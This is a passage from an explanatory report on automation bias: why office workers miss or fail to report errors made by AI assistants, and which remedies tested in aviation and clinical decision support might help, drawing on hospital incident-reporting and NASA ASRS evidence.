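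No experiment described here measured both effects together. Pak and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues prepared the false answers in advance, while Ibrahim and colleagues had no human users to catch the models' mistakes. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to give people real answers from a neutral and a warm version of the same model and count the errors left in their finished work.

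### Why the experiments disagree

Many of the apparent conflicts between studies arise because the researchers changed different aspects of manner. Fewer interruptions leave people with more attention, rebukes can undermine their confidence, and praise may suggest goodwill. There is no reason to expect these changes to affect checking in the same way.

The quiz by Pak and colleagues conflicts with *The Decision to Verify*. Both used chatbots that gave false answers, but people accepted fewer of these answers from the polite chatbot in the first study and more from the warm chatbot in the second. The difference in tone may explain part of the conflict, since "With respect" is formal and slightly distant, while "Amazing question!" is enthusiastic. The strange wording of the polite answers could account for the rest.

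Feedback may also have contributed. Students in the quiz found out within seconds whether they had chosen correctly, so they could learn that a courteous answer was often false. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* got no such feedback. People who never learn which answers were wrong have less chance to discover that a friendly answer is no more likely to be right. Office workers seldom get immediate feedback, so in this respect their situation is closer to that second experiment, in which warmth did harm. Researchers could test this explanation by giving two groups the same warm answers and telling only one group the results.

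The result could also be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues estimated the effect of warmth in nine statistical models, and only one estimate was significant at the 5% level. If warmth had no effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 37%. The tests overlapped, so that figure is only a rough guide. Although the researchers had predicted an effect on agreement, a p-value of .030 among nine tests is weak evidence on its own. The quiz also needs repeating, because its polite group had only 52 students.

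The difference in warmth between the chatbots may also have been too small to reveal much. Participants rated even the neutral chatbots as fairly warm, at 4.78 and 4.49 out of 7 in the two studies by Yazan and colleagues, so these experiments can't show what would happen if an employer replaced a friendly assistant with a curt one.

### Rapport takes longer than one session

The chatbot experiments were also short. *The Decision to Verify* took participants about 20 minutes on average, and *Personalized to Persuade* took a median of about 12. An office worker may talk to the same assistant every day for a year, which is long enough to develop rapport.

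Rapport with an assistant could affect how workers check it. Miller argues that people naturally apply social habits learned with other people to complex machines. Guyton cites research in which people treated even very basic computers politely, and lists conversation over time among the things that make a machine seem human. *The Decision to Verify* cites studies in which people forgave more errors from a human-like chatbot and trusted ChatGPT more if they found it human-like. A worker who sees an assistant this way might hesitate to challenge it, as they might hesitate to ask a helpful colleague for proof.

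Long use could also have the opposite effect. Workers may stop noticing a greeting that seemed charming on the first day, and those who have seen cheerful answers turn out to be wrong may stop reading anything into the tone. A single session can't show which of these effects occurs.

None of these studies followed employees over weeks. The chatbot experiments recruited students or people who signed up online, gave them invented tasks, and tested them once. A study of rapport would need to randomly assign employees to a neutral or warm version of the assistant they use for their ordinary work. The researchers could plant a few harmless errors each week for several months and record how many the employees caught and which source documents they opened.

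## Why errors that workers notice go unreported

Suppose the office worker opens the customer service report, sees that complaints fell by 12%, and corrects the assistant's figure of 21% before the briefing goes to the board. If the worker tells no one, the correction fixes only that briefing. The assistant had misread a scanned table. Reporting the error could warn the assistant's other users and give whoever runs it a chance to fix the fault.

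If 40 colleagues each meet this fault once a month and succeed at each step of checking 90% of the time, they correct 59% of the errors, and about 16 wrong figures get through. If a warning about scanned tables makes them all look at such figures and doubt them, they correct 73%, and about 11 get through. At 480 minutes per missed error, the warning saves the organisation about 44 hours a month, but it saves no time for the worker who wrote it, because they already knew about the fault.

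In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. According to Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their instructions in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

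### What a worker weighs

Reporting takes time, and by then the worker has usually solved their own problem. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, and Anita Tucker examined this in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), which distinguishes errors from problems such as missing supplies. Tucker's research followed 26 nurses in nine hospitals known for good nursing. Something went wrong about once an hour per nurse, and in 93% of cases the nurse found a quick fix, such as taking supplies from the next unit. The nurse also did something about the cause in only 7% of cases, even counting those where the nurse just told someone who might be able to act.

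Most of these failures were problems rather than errors, and people are usually more comfortable reporting an empty cupboard than a mistake. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says that errors cause shame, and that the pressure to look good, be accepted or get promoted gives people more to lose by revealing them in a group.

With an assistant, the worker may also be unsure whose mistake it was. The scan may have been blurred or the request vague, or the worker may have misread a correct answer. Workers who report the error risk being told that they asked the wrong question. They may also doubt that anyone will read the report. Hospitals provide the best measurements of how often such concerns keep people from reporting errors.

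### How much harm hospital systems capture

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) compared hospitals' incident reports with an independent count. Reviewers searched the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The hospitals answered questions about 293 of these events, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

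Hospital administrators then suggested why staff had not reported the rest. The table gives their most common explanations, with possible parallels in office work.

| Why staff did not report the event | Share of all events | Possible parallel with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff usually report such events but did not this time | 25% | The worker was busy or assumed a colleague would report it |
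| No error was apparent | 12% | The wrong figure may have come from a poor scan |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% | "Assistants sometimes make things up" |
| The event did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% | The worker corrected the figure in time |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% | No policy mentions AI errors |
| Such events happen often | 8% | The worker sees similar mistakes every week |

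These explanations are the administrators' judgements, not staff accounts. The 14% also combines failures to recognise harm with failures to report it, and some of the harm involved no error at all. Administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of the events as reportable. Staff reported a little over a third of the remaining events, which they would normally be expected to report. This share is a better guide to what happens after someone notices a problem, though it still depends on the administrators' classification.

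Of the 40 reported events, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five. A nurse who doubted that reporting would change anything would usually have been right, although some investigations may have had benefits that were harder to see.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a later study of patients discharged in October 2018, found that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured and made improvements after even fewer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the investigators could not tell whether the hospitals had captured another 16%. That leaves about 35% that the hospitals clearly had captured. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier 14%, because the later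 study explicitly counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports.

Requiring reports did not solve the problem either. Hospitals reported only five of the 15 patient harm events that they had captured and that federal or state rules required them to report, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

### Why better-led units reported more errors

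In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that detected drug error rates across eight hospital units were higher where staff rated their unit and its nurse manager more highly. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors.

The pattern remained after adjusting for the severity of patients' illness, which might have been greater in the better units. Edmondson then considered whether staff in these units were more willing to talk about errors. A researcher who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates interviewed nurses and watched the units at work. He found that nurses discussed mistakes openly in some units and kept them to themselves in others, and these differences fitted Edmondson's explanation.

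The number of reports depends on both how many errors people make and how many they disclose:

reports = errors × share of errors reported

A unit that makes 60 errors and reports half of them files 30 reports. A unit that makes 100 errors but reports only a fifth of them, because its workers are more afraid, files 20. A manager who ranks units with fewer reports higher will reward the second unit even though it makes more errors, and may teach workers in the first to report less.

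Eight units are a small sample, and Edmondson had no complete count of the errors in each. Her study therefore supports the idea that openness raises the number of reports, but it cannot show that the better-led units made fewer errors.

The same uncertainty arises when a single office compares its error counts over time. Suppose a company's log of assistant errors grows from 20 entries a month to 45 after managers start thanking people for reports. If an audit of a random sample of answers shows that staff used to report 15% of errors and now report 45%, the number of errors has fallen from about 133 a month to 100. Without the audit, the company could easily conclude that its assistant had become worse. The Inspector General's investigators could calculate a capture rate only because physicians had found the harm independently of the hospitals' reports.

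### What NASA offers people who report

Sixteen months after the TWA crash, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can use it to report a mistake or a hazard. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the FAA pays for the system and offers protection to reporters, while NASA receives the reports as an independent third party. Pilots therefore don't have to report their mistakes directly to the agency that can suspend their licences.

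FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will still waive a fine or suspension under conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have reported the violation to NASA within ten days of committing it or learning about it. This gives people a personal reason to report quickly, which the office worker in the earlier example lacks.

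NASA removes names and other identifying details, then returns the date-stamped top strip of the form, which the reporter can use as proof of having reported in time. NASA keeps no copy of the identifying information on the strip. Two analysts screen every report within five working days and may telephone the reporter first if something is unclear.

Reporters can also see results. NASA warns organisations that can fix a hazard, publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from reports, and maintains a public database. In 2023, it passed on a warning that two charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting the charts. NASA cannot order such corrections, and it has issued only about one alert for every 278 reports. But the reporter gets the strip, and any protection that comes with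 it, whether or not the report leads to a change.

NASA's aviation reporting system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA now accepts reports online and through airlines' own reporting programmes, and aviation has grown, so the increase does not mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, so the drop is also a poor measure of how safe each flight was. Hooey quotes Charlie Billings, who helped create the system, as saying that its value lies in studying people's accounts, not in counting events.

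### Reporting an error reveals the use of AI

A worker who reports an assistant's error also discloses that they used the assistant, and managers may hold this against them. A pilot who reports a confusing chart does not have to justify using it, because pilots are expected to use charts.

In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker tested how disclosing AI use affects trust. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports that supervisors trusted employees who had not used AI 68% of the time and employees who had used it 24% of the time. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work.

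Blizovsky (2026) explains in the Hebrew-language article *מחקר* that the 68% and 24% figures come from one experiment. Five of the six studies were games in which trusting another person affected how much real money a participant earned. The sixth was a field study of academic supervisors assessing their graduate students' actual work. The two figures therefore describe decisions in a game, not the shares of employees whom real managers trust. Other results in the series point the same way, but the gap may be a different size in an office.

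A supervisor who cannot see the work may reasonably trust an employee less for using AI, because the work may contain errors the employee missed. But an employee who reports an error gives evidence that they checked. The experiments did not test whether reporting an error would win back some of the lost trust, so applying their results to error reports is an inference.

Company policy seems to affect how much trust is lost when people use AI at work. According to Blizovsky, trust fell even when the organisation permitted AI use, but the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged it. That result doesn't rule out a smaller penalty. Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, also identifies explicit encouragement as the exception. Tangermann says that employees lost trust even in workplaces that encourage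 AI, but may have confused permission with encouragement.

Other research suggests the problem extends beyond one set of games. *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments on trust in supervisors, subordinates, professors and others, and its main result is that disclosing AI use erodes that trust. But Schilke, one of the researchers, says in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust drops even further when someone else exposes the use.

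This seems to favour honesty only if the worker is likely to be found out. Suppose a worker loses one unit of trust by disclosing AI use and two by being exposed. Disclosure is then better for the worker only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. Someone who has already corrected the wrong figure has little to fear, because the finished briefing contains no trace of the mistake. So the workers who catch errors, who have the most useful information for colleagues, may have the least personal reason to share it.

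Some employers add to the risk. Tangermann describes a chief executive who banned AI-generated internal messages after receiving too many of them, and another who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT text. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers that links mistrust within organisations to workers' reluctance to be open about using AI.

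Reporting an error gives other users little warning if the report hides where the error came from. The chief constable of West Midlands Police first told MPs that the false football match came from a Google search, when it had come from Copilot, so other forces using Copilot had no reason to check their own documents.

### Telling the assistant instead

A worker who wants to complain without losing a manager's trust can complain to the assistant. If they write that a figure in its summary of a table should be 12%, a typical assistant apologises, thanks them and corrects the summary within seconds. The correction normally stays in that conversation or that user's account, so a colleague who uploads a similar table can still get the same error. But the worker may feel that they have already reported it.

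An apology might therefore reduce the number of real reports. Like the nurses' quick fixes, it solves the immediate problem and removes the annoyance that might have led the worker to tell someone. A worker who likes the assistant may also feel that reporting it would be petty. This is conjecture, because no study described here has measured whether an assistant's apologies affect error reports.

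Workers remember most about an error when it is corrected, so an assistant that offered to send a report at that moment, with the details already filled in, might instead increase reporting. An employer could test this by randomly assigning staff to versions that give only the corrected answer, add an apology, or add an offer to file a report, and then comparing how many known errors each group reports.

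### Where a report can go in 2026

A worker who does want to report an AI error has several possible channels, none of which does everything that NASA does for aviation.

| Channel | Who receives the report | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button next to an answer | Usually the assistant's developer | Errors that users fix without pressing the button |
| Company log or help desk | The employer | Errors found by people who want to hide their AI use |
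| Medical device report | The manufacturer or regulator | Errors by general-purpose assistants that are not regulated as devices |
| Public AI incident database | Its editors, who draw heavily on news coverage | Errors that someone caught before they became public |

The feedback button is the quickest way to report an error, but the report goes to the developer and does not warn colleagues. Pressing the button may also send the developer the conversation, which is a reason not to use it when the conversation contains a client's documents. A company log can warn colleagues, but the developer won't learn of the error unless the employer passes the report on. Public databases are useful for studying failures that have already caused trouble, such as the false football match, but much less useful for the small errors that workers catch every day.

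Little is known about what share of errors these channels capture. A developer can count how often users press the button, but not how many wrong answers they noticed and did not flag. An employer could estimate the share for its own log as the hospital studies did, by having experts check a random sample of past answers and then counting how many of the errors appear in the log. To tell which unlogged errors had been noticed, it would also have to compare each answer with the finished document and see which errors workers had corrected.

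### Who answers for an unchecked error

Courts have given workers little room to blame the assistant. Air Canada argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that its chatbot was distinct from the company, but the tribunal did not accept this. Blanchard and colleagues add that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. The courts treated these errors as the lawyers' professional failure to check their work, not as excusable faults in a tool.

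The rulings give organisations and professionals a strong reason to check, but they may also discourage reports. If a false citation has already reached a court or client, a lawyer who reports that the assistant invented it also admits to not having checked it. The Inspector General's 2012 study similarly notes that hospitals may have held back some incident reports because releasing them could expose the hospital to liability.

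An employer could follow aviation's example and promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an unintentional error, though it could not guarantee that a court or an angry client would be as lenient. Workers who report errors they caught in time are easier to protect, because those errors have usually harmed nobody, and their reports can still warn other people who use the assistant.

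## Remedies tested in aviation

Reporting systems can pass on only the errors that somebody has noticed. Aviation researchers have tried to help people notice more errors, usually in simulators, where they can make automation fail on purpose and count how many failures people miss. Some remedies worked, at least for the length of a session, while others that seem just as sensible had no measurable effect.

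### A cross-check that nobody made

These remedies need to prevent accidents like the Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, which killed 101 people and which Gawron dates to 29 December 1972. Three crew members and a maintenance specialist on board were all busy with a landing-gear light that had not come on. They believed the autopilot was holding the aircraft at 2,000 feet, but it was sinking towards the dark Everglades. The altimeters showed the descent and a chime sounded, yet nobody reacted until a few seconds before impact.

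A glance at an altimeter would have revealed the problem. The crew knew how to read it, but nobody stayed responsible for watching it while the others dealt with the light.

### Handing a task back for ten minutes

One remedy interrupts the automation before people stop watching it. Researchers call this adaptive task allocation, because the system moves a task between person and machine as circumstances change. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions (*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, 1996). Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated engine task.

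In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. The control groups left the task automated throughout.

All the groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more of them. The sessions ended about 40 minutes later, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last until the next day. The higher detection rate also doesn't show whether people had become better at recognising faults or just more willing to report them.

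An office could copy this by having workers write one summary in ten without the assistant. In the earlier example, a summary took 30 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, so this would add 200 minutes of work per 100 summaries. If a missed error wastes 480 minutes, the practice recovers the added time by preventing one miss in every 240 summaries. A worker who already checks every summary has little to gain, but one who checks a fifth of them misses about four errors per 100 summaries if 5% are wrong, so even a small improvement would recover the time.

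It is less certain that periodically handing tasks back to people would work with conversational assistants. Brian Hilburn, who studied adaptive automation and mental workload, notes that the evidence for the benefits of adaptive automation comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. In those tasks, a person who takes over an engine gauge resumes watching what they had stopped watching. A worker who writes a summary by hand returns to the source report, but doesn't learn where the assistant goes wrong unless they also compare their summary with the assistant's.

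### Letting trainees meet real failures

Most employers tell new users that an assistant makes mistakes. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether it helps to let people experience the mistakes too. They studied 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs.

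All the students learned in training that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly during training for one group. For the other, it failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, and the researchers made sure the students knew about both failures. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, missed the next one, and missed another three later.

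| | Only told about failures | Experienced missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The groups were tiny, so 80% probably means eight people out of ten and 18% two out of eleven, but the difference at the first missed alarm was statistically significant. By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore prevented about two misses for every three people, nearly all at the first missed alarm. That matters a great deal if the first miss could crash an aircraft, but less if it would only put a wrong figure in an internal note.

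The training did not improve the students' checks on the aid's diagnoses. At the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, but a fifth had opened every one and still ordered the wrong repair. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

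People seem to learn to distrust an automated system one function at a time. Showing new staff a wrong percentage from an assistant may teach them to check percentages, but they could still sign a contract with an unusual termination clause because the assistant left that clause out of its list of risks. Training would need to include examples of both wrong figures and omissions, and perhaps new examples whenever the developer replaces the model.

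Experiencing a failure doesn't change everyone's behaviour either. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to let automation sort characters into letters and numbers. Students did not use it less after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

The life-support experiment did not measure a false alarm rate. Students who requested more information may also have spent more time investigating a system that was working properly. The equivalent in an office would be needless challenges to correct answers, and an employer who introduces this training should count those too.

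### A briefing, a reminder and a second person

Skitka's report to NASA includes a larger experiment that compared several remedies. It used the flight simulation in which students had followed wrong prompts despite having reliable gauges. This time 144 students flew it, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Each student or pair received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they had to. The third kind also required checking, and it covered omission and commission errors, how people come to make them and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

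| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 55% |
| "You must check", with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 | 43% |

The explanation significantly reduced commission errors compared with either other briefing. Neither the order to check by itself nor the "Verify" prompt had a reliable effect. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka counted only these two kinds of error, so the results don't show whether the briefed students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

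The prompt closely resembles the notice under many chat windows that the assistant can make mistakes. It appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't help students decide which ones to doubt. An employer could also explain to workers how people go wrong, which would take little more effort than displaying a notice. But students briefed this way still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. They also flew only four short flights after the briefing, whereas a worker who hears the same explanation at induction may have forgotten it by the third month.

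The most surprising result is that two people did no better than one. Students missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time:

0.31 × 0.31 = 0.096

Pairs showed nothing close to this improvement. One reason may be that the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. In one experiment that the report cites, people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

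A parallel study at NASA found that professional pilots in two-person crews still made both kinds of error, so a second pilot doesn't eliminate the problem. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether a second pilot reduces the problem.

This is a reason for offices to be careful about requiring a second person to approve AI-assisted work. If the worker assumes that the manager will check the figures and the manager assumes that the worker already has, both will sign the briefing without checking them. It might help to divide the work, with one person checking every number against the source and the other reading the source for anything the summary leaves out. Skitka's pairs shared responsibility for all the monitoring, so the experiment did not test this arrangement.

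### Making people answer for their accuracy

Holding people accountable has produced conflicting results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues held professional pilots accountable in the simulated flights that included the false engine fire, it had no significant effect.

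The experimenter's instructions may have added little to the pilots' accountability, because pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator for their flying. Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so the same instructions change their situation more.

Mosier and colleagues then compared pilots by how accountable they felt, regardless of their instructions. Pilots who felt accountable were significantly more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment and had not randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable, so the result may only reflect that careful people both check more and feel more responsible.

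Many office workers are closer to the students because they bear little of the loss from a missed error, so accountability might change their behaviour more than it changed the pilots'. The effect would depend on what they had to answer for. Workers who must sometimes show where a figure came from have a reason to open the report, but a manager who counts finished briefings gives them a reason to skip checks. However, people who fear blame may hide the errors they find.

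### Confidence that changes with the situation

Knowing that a system is right 90% of the time doesn't help a user tell which advice is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that gives users some indication of when to doubt the advice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so wrong advice can make the problem worse.

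Fifteen of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence in its own performance. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

That last result depends on quick feedback, which most office work lacks. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel and see within moments that the aircraft is not recovering. Someone who puts a wrong figure in a briefing gets no such signal, so a confidence display would have to prevent the error.

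Flagging uncertain answers could still save a lot of checking if the assistant flags its wrong answers more often than its right ones. In the earlier example, a worker who checked the 150 flagged answers could catch up to 60 errors. A worker who knew only that the assistant was 90% reliable, and checked 150 answers at random, would come across about 15.

Pilots under pressure may not want to weigh confidence levels. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* describes early feedback on two prototype aids that help pilots decide where to divert a flight. The pilots wanted a guarantee that the system was trustworthy and were unwilling to work out, during an emergency, how far to trust it. They seemed to prefer an aid that unobtrusively pointed to relevant data over one that ranked the options. A worker with a briefing due in ten minutes may likewise find a link to the right table more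 useful than a confidence percentage.

### What airlines adopted

Airlines acted before experiments had settled these questions. After a number of accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault, they introduced crew resource management. Shively, Lachter and colleagues define this as applying human factors knowledge so that teams make effective use of all their resources. Among other things, it encourages pilots to ask for their colleagues' opinions. Medicine later adopted it. Aviation regulators also publish teaching material on the subject, such as the booklet on teamwork in the Civil Aviation Safety Authority's *Safety behaviours* (2019), an Australian course for pilots.

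Airlines also give the pilot who isn't flying a defined job. This "pilot monitoring" watches the flight path and the other pilot's actions, and makes callouts, which are set phrases spoken at particular moments, such as when the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude or strays from it. The US regulator, the FAA, set out such duties in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). Its earlier safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

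These measures are based mainly on accident investigations and professional judgement. None of the experiments described here compared crews who made callouts with crews who did not. Flying has become much safer since 1972, but airlines have also gained better engines, simulators and ground-proximity warnings, so the accident record can't show how much the monitoring duties contributed.

Monitoring duties may still work despite Skitka's null result for pairs, since the students in that study had no callouts and no experience of working as a crew. The guidance on manual flying may also miss part of the problem. Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their ability to navigate and recognise failed instruments had suffered more. Pilots who fly an approach by hand are practising the skills that seem to need practice least, unless they also navigate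 and cross-check without the computer.

A pilot who must say the altitude aloud has to read the altimeter first, and offices could copy this feature of callouts. A worker can tick a box marked "checked" without opening the report. If they instead had to enter the page number and the original totals next to the figure ("p. 14: 1,240 to 1,090"), they would have to find the table, and would have a good chance of noticing that the fall was 12% rather than 21%. This is an inference from how callouts work and would need its own test.

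### What a desk lacks

Most of these remedies rely on arrangements that are standard in a cockpit and rare in an office.

| | Cockpit | Typical desk with a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Separate instruments, always in view | A source document that the worker must find and open, if one exists |
| What counts as a failure | Often a defined limit, such as a gauge in the red zone | Often a judgement, such as whether a summary leaves out something essential |
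| Who checks | A licensed pilot with assigned monitoring duties | Usually the person who asked the question |
| Practice with failures | Regular simulator training | Usually none after an introduction to the tool |
| Feedback | Often within seconds | Months later, or never |

Unlike pilots in flight, office workers can usually stop and check an AI assistant's summary. A remedy that takes ten minutes may be impossible during a landing approach but practical before a board meeting.

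The lack of independent evidence is the hardest difference to overcome. The remedies that make pilots look more often all depend on a trustworthy gauge. A worker who asks the assistant a general question, with no document to check the answer against, may read the answer more closely and still not learn whether it is right. For that kind of work, an employer would first have to provide something to check against, for example by requiring the assistant to link each factual claim to a page that the worker can open.

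### Planting known errors in the work

Offices have no simulator, but an employer could insert a few known errors among the assistant's answers and tell workers afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors would give workers practice and feedback, and would let the employer measure the miss rate directly.

Laboratory research on visual search offers some support. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on each response. This helped them keep a suitable threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again and feedback was poor. Lowering the threshold should produce more false alarms as well as fewer misses. The task was also very different from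 reading a summary, and no experiment described here has planted errors in the everyday answers that office workers get from a chat assistant.

Planting errors could also make checking worth a worker's time. In the earlier example, workers who bore a quarter of the loss from an error had reason to check only if more than 5.2% of answers were wrong. If the assistant's own error rate is 3%, planting errors in a little over 2% of answers would bring the total to that level. This works only if missing a planted error is about as bad for the worker as missing a real one, so the employer would have to attach some consequence to the results.

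Those results would be too imprecise to identify careless workers. A worker who gets one planted error a week and catches six of twelve in a quarter has an estimated miss rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 79%. A team of 40 would get 480 planted errors in the same quarter, which narrows the interval to roughly 45% to 55% if the errors are independent. An employer could use the team's results to compare two kinds of training.

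The main danger is that planted errors reach a client or affect a decision. If the team misses half of the 480, the employer has to withdraw 240 false statements before that happens. A recall procedure that works 98% of the time would still miss about five, and at 480 minutes each, those would take up around 38 hours. Workers may also resent the test, or become so suspicious that they needlessly recheck correct answers.

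Employers could use old work to keep planted errors from reaching clients. They could mix wrong answers into a batch of last year's summaries and give workers half an hour to find them, with the source reports at hand. This would train workers to recognise errors, but it would not show how often they look for errors on an ordinary day, because they would know that the exercise contained some.

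## Remedies tested in clinical decision support

Clinical work is more like office work than flying is, because a clinician reads a written recommendation about one case and decides whether to follow it, usually with time to recheck the evidence. Clinicians have used computers to suggest diagnoses and check prescriptions for decades, so researchers were testing ways to prevent misplaced reliance long before language models arrived.

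### What the older systems taught

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt collected this research in a systematic review published in 2012, which Goddard also presents in a doctoral thesis. Their first search returned 14,457 papers from healthcare, aviation and other fields. They pooled trials that compared people who received wrong advice with people who received none, and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. A clinician who would get 30 of 100 cases wrong without advice would get about 38 wrong with wrong advice.

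In four studies, participants gave an answer, saw the system's advice and could then change their answer. They replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. This "negative switching" is unusually clear evidence of automation bias, because the participants had already found the right answer. But hardly any of the healthcare studies stated how often the system was right, so their rates are hard to apply elsewhere.

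Most remedies had been tested in only one or two studies. People relied on a system more appropriately when they knew how it reached its advice. Training reduced complacency more clearly than it reduced automation bias. People were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen, and too much on-screen detail made them less cautious. Wrong advice seemed to do less harm when the display described a problem than when it told users what to do, perhaps because users who are told what to do skip a step of the decision. Similarly, in the later fact-checking experiment with Gemini, quoted evidence misled raters less than verdicts did.

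### A confidence signal for each case

The review also credited the aircraft-icing experiment, in which pilots relied on an aid more appropriately when it continually updated its confidence. A randomised trial from June 2026, the follow-up to Qazi and colleagues' study, applies a similar idea to language models. Its 72 physicians, all with AI training, diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contain planted errors. The trial tests a nudge that tells physicians how accurate the model generally is and uses a colour to show the confidence in each recommendation.

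The general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so only the colour can show a physician which recommendations to doubt. A warning colour, like an assistant's expressions of doubt, helps only if it appears more often with wrong advice than with correct advice.

Some wrong recommendations would still get a reassuring colour, and physicians may check those less carefully than they would without colours. The nudge could also make physicians reject correct advice that gets a warning colour. Measuring the nudge's effect properly therefore requires cases with correct advice as well as cases with wrong advice.

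A hospital would also have to assign the colours without knowing the correct answers. It could ask the model how confident it is, ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, or compare several models. These methods fail when a model makes the same mistake every time or when different models share a mistake. Tests with planted errors may make the colours look more reliable than they are, because a model may recognise an error somebody else inserted more easily than its own. A hospital would need to test the colours on real cases with known outcomes, and again when the developer replaced the model.

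### Judging before seeing the advice

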